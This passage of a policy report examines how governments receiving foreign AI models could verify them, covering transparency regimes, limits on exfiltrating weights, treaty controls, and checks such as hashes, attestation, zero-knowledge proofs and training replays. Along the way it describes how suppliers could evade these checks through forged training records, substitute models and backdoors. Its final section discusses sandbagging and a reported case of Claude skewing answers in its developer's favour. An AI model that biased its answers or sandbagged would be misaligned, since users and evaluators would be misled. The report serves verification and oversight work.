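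To separate fraud from honest differences, the supplier could give the recipient complete records of a few small training runs, which the recipient would repeat exactly before changing anything. If its loss curves matched the supplier's, the recipient would know that its code, data and settings were right. The comparison has to cover the whole run, because Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell.

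### Why small-scale success may not carry over

Many improvements help less as models grow. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW, several of which were reputed to double training speed. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Microsoft AI also warns that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often diminish with more compute. One reason, according to *Navigating LLM Valley*, is that training on many machines changes the communication overhead, which a test on one chip cannot show.

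A state that tests a method only on small models can also badly underestimate its value. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In small experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest loss and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. They estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs.

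An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of ten, and they attribute most of the rest to methods that help only when a lot of compute is used. If they are right, a country with few chips gains much less from a rival's secrets than the rival does. A package of improvements also brings a smaller gain than the separate results suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain was 7.9 times, although multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7.

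*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that loss follows regular patterns even in tiny models if researchers tune them rigorously, and that large models are less sensitive to their settings. A laboratory can therefore choose the best method at small scale and use it at large scale. But the paper also warns that small errors compound in numerical forecasts. Xin ran into this problem when predicting the best setting for the largest model from the two smaller ones. The prediction was 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, and using it would have raised the loss by up to 0.002 bits per byte, a large part of the 0.005 at stake. A recipient can trust a good small-scale test to show whether a method works, but should not pay a price that depends on exactly how well it will work on a model a thousand times larger.

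To check a supplier's claim about how a method performs at scale, a recipient needs evidence from large runs. It could get this from the supplier's logs or by having its own engineers in the control room. Such evidence is most needed for post-training, which tests of pre-training loss do not cover. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning (in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results) on about 10,500 chips. Few recipients could repeat a run of that size to check a claim.

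### Four levels of openness

A supplier that hands over methods one at a time can hold some back. In AI 2040, a scenario published in July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes a more radical approach. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together, and each would verify what the other was doing. The group compares four regimes for AI research and recommends the most open.

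| Regime | Who sees the research | What leaves the research data centres | Share of algorithms expected to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public | Code, documents and results, up to a speed limit | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers inside a secure site, and American and Chinese auditors | Redacted reports, finished models, and the researchers when they go home | 47% |
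| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages | Finished models only | 14% |
| Halt | Nobody, because no large-scale research takes place | Nothing new | No estimate |

Under total research transparency, anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments with the same access as company staff. The weights, much of the training data and some of the settings would stay secret. Because results depend so much on settings, outsiders who read the code might still fail to reproduce a result on their own computers, but they could repeat the experiment inside the data centre.

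Filtered transparency lets governments check each other without telling the public everything. Its main weakness is that a researcher can memorise an algorithm and leave the building with it. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping everyone inside, but so little information would come out that the two governments would have to rely on the auditors they had sent in. A halt to compute-intensive research is the simplest option to verify, because inspectors would only need to establish that nobody was doing such research, and could do so without seeing any algorithms.

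The leak figures are very rough guesses, and the group says its members are not security experts. The figures are also hard to use because the group does not give a period over which the leaks would happen. A figure of 14 per cent would be alarming over a month but very good over ten years. The figure for total transparency is below 100 per cent because some progress consists of large datasets that the regime would not publish. The order of the three regimes is plausible, but the difference between 47 and 67 per cent is too uncertain to base a treaty on.

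### What a speed limit can and cannot protect

The group would limit the data leaving the research centres to about one megabyte per second, so that it could publish research without leaking the model weights. The limit works because the weights take up far more data than a written description of a research idea.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| A written description of an algorithm | 100 kilobytes | A tenth of a second |
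| A body of training code | 50 megabytes | 50 seconds |
| A small model | 10 gigabytes | Nearly 3 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 18 days |
| A very large model | 10 terabytes | 116 days |

The last figure assumes that a thief can use the whole connection. Under the plan, users would bid for bandwidth and a public database would keep a copy of everything sent out, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research. A thief who could hide them in 1 per cent of the traffic would need about 32 years to send out ten terabytes.

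Several things could weaken this protection. If ten sites each had their own allowance and held the same model, a thief with access to all of them could copy it out in 12 days. A thief could steal a small model in an afternoon. Finished models also have to be sent to the data centres that serve the public, over a much faster connection that needs separate protection. The limit does not protect algorithms, because a thief could send out the written description in under two minutes even over a connection a thousand times slower.

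### The case for openness

The group mainly argues that publication would help governments make better rules. If only a company's staff understand its latest methods, officials have to take advice from people with a large financial interest in the answer. Publication would let academics and rival companies look for mistakes.

Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR describes the present system on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR recently studied the risk that AI systems at four leading companies might escape human control. It had to show in advance why each question mattered to that risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they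 knew of any unlocked doors. With full transparency, evaluators could follow up on anything that looked odd and very easily check whether a company obeyed a rule.

Openness might also weaken the incentive to race. Suppose a company is considering a design whose reasoning humans cannot read. Today it might go ahead because it fears a competitor will do so first. If every competitor could immediately see and copy the result, the company would pay for the research and gain no lead. The argument is weaker for companies whose advantage lies in chips or customers, since publication would not remove that advantage.

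Recipients of foreign models have their own reason to want openness. A developer could train a model to secretly serve the developer's interests, and a complete public record of the training would make that much harder to hide. A ministry that depends on a foreign model may benefit more from such a record than from any single algorithm.

Cotra acknowledges that some of the world's most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects that governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies had to publish every result, they might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

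### Covert projects and missing decisions

Published methods would also reach any secret project a government was running in breach of the deal. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and would respond by slowing the discovery of new algorithms and steering companies towards progress that is hard to copy, such as software built for particular hardware or methods that need a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results give that strategy some support, because a covert project with few chips would gain little from the methods that depend most on scale.

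Critics of the plan fear that open research could lead to a method efficient enough to train a dangerous system on ordinary computers. Controlling the large data centres would then be too late to prevent this. Researchers have often built on published ideas, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with Google's transformer. Sharing research only between the two governments would delay the spread of such a method, but each government could use it without the other knowing. Such a method is less likely because past gains came mostly with scale, but a new kind of AI remains possible.

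*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the work and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. If talks fail, each side can also destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own. The critique argues that states sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by threats, and gives the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example.

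A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. The critic answered that the looseness would stop states from signing, because a government would be exposing its economy to a rival that might use the threat in an unrelated quarrel. Experts may also never agree on whether an AI project has become dangerous, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise.

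The critic is more convincing on whether states would sign, but also offers no procedure and doubts that any rule could suit both the United States and China. Total transparency also removes a milder penalty for cheating. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, a leading state that catches its rival cheating stops sharing with it. A state that has promised to publish everything can stop sharing with a rival only by closing its laboratories to the whole world.

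### Restricting research instead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction, and it proposes stopping the dangerous research altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of what Meta used for Llama 3, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

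Limits on compute would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. Gundlach and colleagues question the analysis behind this estimate and find that progress at small scale has been much slower. The limits might therefore last longer than the estimate implies, though a sudden breakthrough could still make them ineffective.

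Article VIII covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training outside monitored sites. An international body would class each activity as "controlled" (allowed under monitoring) or "banned". States could not fund, teach, publish or share banned research. A country that sent an ally its best new training method could therefore break the treaty. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

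Under Article IX, the United States and China would verify compliance by interviewing researchers who had worked on restricted topics, tracking where they were employed, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Precedents include American law, which since 1946 has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, and an international centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

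Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. They also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor scientists. Their treaty would slow the spread of dangerous methods better than total transparency, but would leave the public with less evidence about whether the rules were sensible. The choice depends mainly on whether a secret project that exploits published methods seems more likely than bad regulation that outsiders could have corrected. The AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation. Neither side has strong evidence about how good secret projects would be.

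### Safety research that rivals can share

States that reject both extremes could start by sharing research that makes AI safer. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for AI research with the same features.

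A state that works with a rival on AI research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than itself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. Even safety research can carry the first of these risks. For example, training models on human judgements of their answers made them safer but also more useful.

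Bucknall and colleagues rate two areas as easier than the rest. One is shared protocols, such as a common way to report accidents, because these mostly record what both sides already know. The other is verification, meaning methods for checking a claim about a system or data centre. A tool that confirms how much compute a training run used, for example, does not improve the model.

Shared infrastructure and joint testing carry more risk. A computing cluster for safety research can also train dangerous models. Test methods can reveal how to improve a model's performance. The instruction to think "step by step", for example, began as a simple prompt and greatly improved performance on many tasks. The two sides could begin with tests for bias or false statements, which would reveal less than tests of cyberattack skills.

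During verification research, one side might build a hidden flaw into the tools and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. A standard procedure for replication tests would be a good early project. Rivals could agree on how to tune a baseline, which model sizes to train and what records to exchange, then test the procedure on methods both have already published.

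## Checking that the model delivered is the model promised

Replication tests show whether a shared method works. A state that receives a finished model must instead check whether anyone altered the files in transit, whether they contain the model that the supplier uses or that evaluators tested, and whether that model came from the training run the supplier declared.

A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a supplier promises to deliver the model that an independent institute tested in March, and states that it trained the model only on licensed text. If the supplier sends a weaker model, the files may arrive intact, but they are not the ones the institute tested. If it sends the tested model but had also trained it on stolen hospital records, the files are intact and the evaluation applies to them, but the statement about the training data is false.

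### Files that nobody altered

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual choice, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. The supplier computes the hash and sends it by a separate route, perhaps with a diplomat. The recipient computes it again from the files that arrive and compares the two. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. A program that reads one gigabyte a second would take 26 minutes to hash Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes.

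The hash check can detect a change to a single bit. Suppose one weight out of 2.8 trillion is 0.5, which a common 16-bit format stores as 0011111100000000. Changing the last bit to 1 would make the weight 0.50390625. No user would notice, but about half the bits in the hash would change, and the files would fail the check.

A harmless conversion also breaks the match. Some software needs each weight stored in 32 bits instead of 16. In the 32-bit format, 0.5 is the same 16 bits followed by 16 zeros. Every weight keeps its exact value, so the model is the same, but the file's contents have changed and so has its hash. The recipient therefore cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the model was sabotaged or only converted to another format.

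The recipient should therefore check the original files and do any conversion itself. Alternatively, the two sides could agree to hash the weights in a fixed order and format, however the files store them. Neither approach works if the recipient receives only a compressed version with, say, 4 bits per weight, because compression discards information needed to recover the original. To check the compressed version, the recipient would also need the original files and software that compresses them in exactly the same way every time.

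A matching hash does not show who produced the file, so the supplier adds a digital signature. It signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.

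1. The supplier's software computes a hash of every file in the package, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. It lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the whole manifest and puts the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
3. The recipient's software checks the signature, computes every hash again and compares the results with the manifest.

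Signing the files together prevents someone from swapping one of them. A tokenizer from another version, for example, could ruin a model's answers even if its weights are correct. NVIDIA describes using the standard to sign each model version, and IBM gives users of its Granite models instructions for checking the signature and the signer's identity.

The standard accepts several kinds of key, including self-signed certificates. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate in a government's name, so the recipient has to get the public key through a channel it trusts. The two governments could exchange public keys when they sign the agreement.

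A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show that this is the best model the supplier has. The signature would still be valid if the supplier had deliberately weakened the model before signing it, or if the model contained a backdoor. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, adds that signing the files covers neither the training data nor the answers that the model later gives. Recipients can learn a little more by comparing the hashes of their files. If a supplier promised five states the same model, differing hashes would show that it had not sent them all the same files.

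### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

If evaluators had the weights, they can publish a hash of the files they tested, and the recipient can compare it with the hash of the files delivered. This check is easy and close to conclusive, so an agreement that covers weights should require it. Hosted access is harder to check because the recipient never sees the files.

Hosted versions of the same model often differ, sometimes unintentionally. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version in how the model used software tools. Anthropic took weeks to find a bug that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens. A supplier can also deliberately alter what it serves to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this,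 including using a smaller model, compressing the weights, skipping layers and reducing the amount of reasoning.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source. A ministry that suspects foreigners get a worse model than domestic customers do could use this test to compare the two services, if it can buy both.

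1. It sends the same prompts to both, many times each, because a model's answers vary.
2. It scores the similarity of each pair of answers, for example by counting the positions where both have the same character.
3. It compares the average similarity within each service's answers with the average between the two services. If both run the same model, these should be close.
4. It shuffles the answers between the two groups thousands of times and repeats the calculation. If the real gap is bigger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, it concludes that the services differ.

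This procedure gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A ministry that ran it every week would get two or three false alarms a year from an honest supplier, so it should repeat a failed test before it complains. The test needs only the model's answers, so it is suitable for closed models. Its developers published a million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions, for others to test their methods on.

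A supplier could try to avoid detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this case. For each prompt, the recipient gets one answer from the service and typically 100 from its own copy of the reference model. It ranks the service's answer among the 100, using the probabilities the reference model assigns. If the service is running the reference model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any rank, while a substitute's answers cluster at certain ranks. The prompts resemble ordinary requests, so the supplier cannot pick them out and answer them with the real model.

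A much sharper test is possible if the supplier cooperates. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random numbers, generated from a starting value called a seed, and picks the token with the highest total. If the supplier reveals the seed, someone with the weights can calculate which token the model should have chosen at each point. Karvonen and colleagues' test measures how far the service's choices stray from the calculated ones. When the supplier is honest, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly.

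The researchers tried this on two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, with the false-alarm rate set at 1 per cent. About 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the promised 16-bit ones almost perfectly. Detecting compression of only the model's short-term memory of the conversation took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the 30-billion-parameter model, using different chips for the service and the check produced enough harmless variation to hide a small change in the randomness setting. A different way of combining the scores recovered most of the test's power. The largest of these models is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, so the same error rates may not hold for frontier models.

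If the supplier withholds the seed, the recipient can still check how probable the answers are on average. This check needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect compression. The supplier can also defeat it by adjusting the randomness until the averages match.

Unlike comparing weights, comparing answers checks everything between the user and the model, including filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their filters, so a hash of the weights could not distinguish them, but a set of cybersecurity questions would do so quickly.

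### Fingerprints

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Anyone who knows the question can send it to a hosted service, and getting that answer back suggests that the service runs this model or one derived from it. The check takes a few requests and doesn't require access to the weights.

Planted fingerprints are better for detecting stolen models than for checking that a supplier has delivered the model it promised. The supplier knows the secret question, so it could train a weaker model to give the same answer. Provenance tests avoid this problem by looking for similarities that nobody planted. Separately trained models respond differently in many small ways, whereas a copy that has had some further training still behaves mostly like the original. Such a test can identify a model's family, but a full-strength model and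 a weakened copy might both pass.

Activation fingerprints identify a version more precisely. Activations are the intermediate values a network calculates on the way to an answer. The supplier sends a compressed record of them with each answer, and someone who holds the weights repeats the calculation and compares the results. *TOPLOC* needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in its developers' tests with altered models, prompts and precision. Karvonen and colleagues found it less reliable, because its single threshold missed small changes such as compressed weights. Their own version detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

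Under both methods, a supplier could write the answer with another model, then run the promised model over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint. This costs as much as honest service, so both methods deter a supplier that wants to save money, but not one that wants to control what a foreign ministry reads.

### Attestation by the chip

Remote attestation gives the recipient a signed statement from the hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

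1. The recipient sends a fresh random number, so that the supplier cannot reuse an old statement.
2. The processor computes hashes of the software and weights that it has loaded.
3. It signs the hashes and the random number with a private key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those that evaluators published.

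*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests this as a way to show that the deployed model is the one another country evaluated. The weights stay secret, because the recipient sees only their hash. Attestation can also control who gets a key. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a design that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in June 2025, in which a server releases keys to a machine only if measurements of every stage of its start-up are correct. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a similar exchange, with the key divided among several servers.

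The recipient has to trust the chip's manufacturer and everything in its security design. Song notes that this includes the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to indirect leaks, for instance through timing. According to noze, NVIDIA's own description of the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion is serious between states because the supplier owns the building and can work on the chips undisturbed. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a well-resourced government. If the manufacturer is in the supplier's country, officials might also order it to sign something false.

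### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used, such as a model's weights. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights like a hash. It later produces a proof that running the model with the committed weights on the user's request gives the answer the user received. The recipient can check the proof with ordinary software, without having to trust the supplier or a chipmaker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

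Until recently, this took too much computation to be practical for large models. The table compares an early system, zkLLM, with three from autumn 2026: the sampled proofs in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), and Anthropic's FlashProve. Karvonen and colleagues give the times for zkLLM, and Solberg gives most of the figures for FlashProve.

| System | Largest model | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
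|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass through the model, after 986 seconds of preparation | 183 kilobytes for a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of 163 parts of the calculation | 4 megabytes | No |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 140 megabytes | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, when it works in batches | 19 megabytes | Yes |

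Sable needs one high-end graphics card, takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary service spends processing the same input. Lim and Yong's run on the 70-billion-parameter model needed a machine with two terabytes of memory, could handle only eight tokens, and took more than 13 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in a form suitable for proofs. Even small models are slow without specialised chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens a minute for a 0.27-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor.

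A supplier need only prove that a sample of its answers came from the promised model. If proving an answer takes 80 times as much computing as producing it, proving one answer in a thousand adds 8 per cent to the supplier's computing. If 1 per cent of answers come from a substitute model, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The recipient must choose which answers to check after the supplier has given them, because otherwise the supplier could use the promised model only when it expects a check.

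Sampling within a single answer is much weaker. Lim and Yong prove the start and end of the calculation plus three random parts of the other 161, so the chance of checking a single falsified part is only 3 in 161. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take 160 separate checks. Song's system also samples, and by default it tolerates a supplier that skips almost half the computation. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time needed further, to a few thousandths of a second, by checking the values along one path through the network. Each check discloses some of the weights, which a supplier of closed models would probably refuse to allow.

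By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. It does not check the random choices that make most services' answers vary, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including those choices, but it leaks information about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. This leak rules out Sable for closed models but does no harm to open ones.

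Most of these systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI chips round their results in ways that are hard to describe in a proof. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. Its versions of two other models scored less than two percentage points below the originals in school-level mathematics and general knowledge. The loss is tolerable for many uses, but evaluators have to test the whole-number version, since that is the one the supplier can prove it used. Song's approach avoids the conversion by allowing for rounding at each step, though its main complete proof is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

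Lim and Yong note that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name", so someone still has to connect it to the promised model. Anyone can compute the commitment from the files if the weights are open. If they are closed, evaluators with access could compute it while testing the model and then publish the commitment. A ministry abroad could then check that its answers came from the tested weights, without the ministry or the public ever seeing the weights.

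### Records of the training run

A recipient may also care how the supplier made the model. A treaty might cap the computing power for a training run or ban certain data, or the recipient may want to rule out an undeclared final stage of training. Signatures and proofs of inference cannot show how the supplier made the model, because the weights contain no readable record of it.

The supplier can provide a training transcript. It contains the starting weights, the code and settings, the hash of each batch of data in the order of use, and checkpoints saved along the way. *Training Witnesses* (2026) expresses the idea as a chain. If θ is the model's weights, s the optimizer's state and d the next batch of data, an honest procedure f produces each step from the last:

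(θ₁, s₁) = f(θ₀, s₀, d₀), then (θ₂, s₂) = f(θ₁, s₁, d₁), and so on.

Anyone with the transcript can take one link, run f and check whether it produces the declared result. *Training Witnesses* also limits the length of the code that defines f. Otherwise a supplier could hide information in the code, such as parts of a finished model, and the run would pass even though the model had learned little from the declared data.

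This approach goes back to proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021. *OVIG* (2026) explains that the trainer records the settings, batches and intermediate weights, and a verifier replays selected updates. The scheme was originally meant to settle who owned a model, since a thief would have the final weights but no record of the training. Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, used a similar transcript to check what data a model was trained on. It also added a test of memorization that needs little compute. A model usually predicts a piece of text better just after training on it, so a checkpoint that shows no sign of this effect on its latest declared batch is suspicious.

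Replaying part of a run is expensive but possible. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and the verifier replays 20 at random. That costs 2 per cent of the original run, or $6 million if the run cost $300 million. The verifier has an 88 per cent chance of hitting at least one falsified interval if the supplier falsified 100, but only a 2 per cent chance if it falsified one. This matters because a short stage of extra training may be enough to plant a backdoor. Storing the checkpoints is also a burden, since a thousand copies of a model as large as Kimi K3 would fill about 1.6 petabytes.

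Choosing which intervals to replay more carefully could improve the odds of catching a hidden change. *ReplayAudit* (2026) has the trainer seal a record of the loss and the size of the weight changes in each interval, then uses rankings of the intervals on these measures to decide which to replay. It covers fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. This is a sensible place to start because fine-tuning runs need little enough computing power to replay in large part and are an obvious place to hide a change.

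Researchers have found several ways to forge training records. A dishonest supplier can start with the finished model and work backwards to a plausible training history, using a fraction of the computing power that real training needs. It can start from a model that already contains the forbidden knowledge and claim that those starting weights are random. It can also spread unauthorised changes over many steps, keeping each one small enough that the verifier mistakes it for rounding error. A verifier can block some of these tricks by dictating the random seed for the starting weights and the order of the data, and by requiring the supplier to commit to each checkpoint during the run. Small changes are harder to stop because the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch.

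A replay also exposes the supplier's secrets, including its code, settings and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and they call that "a tall order". Even a perfect transcript covers only the run it describes, so ruling out other runs requires monitoring whole data centres.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training would protect the secrets, but they are far from covering a complete run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds to prove calculations on 512 tokens for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, plus about two minutes of preparation per billion parameters. *ReplayAudit* notes that this method deals with properties of the final model, not with every training step. At 130.6 seconds per proof, proving every 512 tokens of a 15-trillion-token dataset would take a single machine about 120,000 years.

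### Rounding differences and exact replay

A verifier cannot always insist on an exact match, because AI chips often give different results for the same calculation. They round after each addition, and the order of the additions can vary. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000.4 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

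Such differences are tiny, but a language model can magnify them. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error may determine which one the model picks, and every token after that can change. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters received the same input 1,000 times, with the deliberate randomness turned off, and produced 80 different outputs. Training is even more sensitive to rounding, because each step builds on the rounded results of the previous one.

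Some methods tolerate the differences. *OVIG* compares gradients, the calculated directions in which training adjusts the weights, and accepts any gap within a limit set by experiment. This allows different chips and needs no special software, but it also lets a cheat make changes that stay within the known limit.

Other researchers try to remove the differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that models running on NVIDIA chips usually give identical results under identical conditions. The variation mostly arises because the number of requests that a chip handles together changes from moment to moment, and this changes the order of the additions. A supplier can make its answers exactly repeatable if it records five things:

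- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format it used;
- how it divided the model among the chips;
- the software versions;
- the number of requests in each batch.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor. For one block of a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) also reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. A recipient that holds the weights could therefore check a supplier's records without owning the same chips. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sampled records gives a 96 per cent chance of catching a supplier that falsifies one record in a thousand. About 30 server processors could check that many in a day, even for a large model.

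The method in *Vosti* (2026) instead keeps the order of operations the same for each request, however many others share the chip, so the supplier doesn't need to record batch sizes. Earlier software of this kind slowed models by about 20 per cent, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that its latest version causes negligible slowdown when generating text. Exact repeatability looks like a reasonable condition for an agreement on hosted access.

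Verifying training will take longer. Some training software adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, and nobody can reproduce that order afterwards. Cankaya notes that repeatable alternatives exist and that leading developers already favour them because they make training more stable. But a developer has to use them throughout the run, both in its own code and in code from its suppliers. A finished run cannot be made repeatable, so a state that may later want to verify a model's training has to get the developer to agree before training begins. The verifier may also have to reproduce how the original run divided its work among thousands of chips, which a small country could do only in someone else's data centre.

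The table sets out what a recipient can get from each method.

| Method | What it proves | What it reveals to the recipient | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The files match the ones that the supplier or an evaluator hashed | Nothing beyond the files | Minutes of computing |
| Signed manifest | The holder of the key signed these files, and nobody has changed them since | The signer's identity | Minutes, plus a safe exchange of keys |
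| Comparison of answers | Two services probably run the same model | Nothing beyond the answers | Many repeated requests, and some false alarms |
| Comparison with a shared seed | The service probably uses the promised weights and settings | The seed; the tester must already hold the weights | Hundreds to thousands of tokens per test |
| Planted fingerprint | The model probably belongs to a certain family | The secret question | A few requests |
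| Activation fingerprint | Somebody ran the promised model over this text | A compressed record of activations; the tester must already hold the weights | A few bytes per token, and a repeat of the calculation |
| Remote attestation | The chip loaded the stated software and weights, if its security holds | Hashes of both | Suitable chips, and trust in their maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The committed weights produced this answer, or the part of it that the proof covers | Almost nothing about the weights | About 70 to 90 times ordinary processing for FlashProve |
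| Exact replay of inference | The declared model, chips and software produced this answer | Details of the set-up; the tester must already hold the weights | Good records, and a few dozen processors for daily samples |
| Partial replay of training | The replayed intervals are genuine | Code, settings and data, unless a trusted site does the work | A few per cent of the training run, plus storage |
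| Zero-knowledge proof of training | So far, certain properties of the final model | Very little | Minutes for small models, and far too much for a complete leading run |

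## Testing a shared model for hidden changes and withheld abilities

A recipient can use a matching hash and a valid signature to confirm which model it has, but not how that model will behave. The supplier may have built hidden behaviours into the genuine model. A backdoor could make it write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. The model could favour the supplier's interests, for example by recommending the supplier's companies to a ministry that asks for neutral advice. It could also sandbag, which means performing below its real ability when tested. A supplier might want this to deliver less than it promised, or to make evaluators underestimate a dangerous skill.

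Some of these faults are unintended. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes asking Anthropic's Claude how likely the boom in AI investment was to collapse. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, but not to users who mentioned Google or OpenAI. A test can therefore show that a model is biased without showing that its developer intended the bias.

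### What the theory of undetectable backdoors implies

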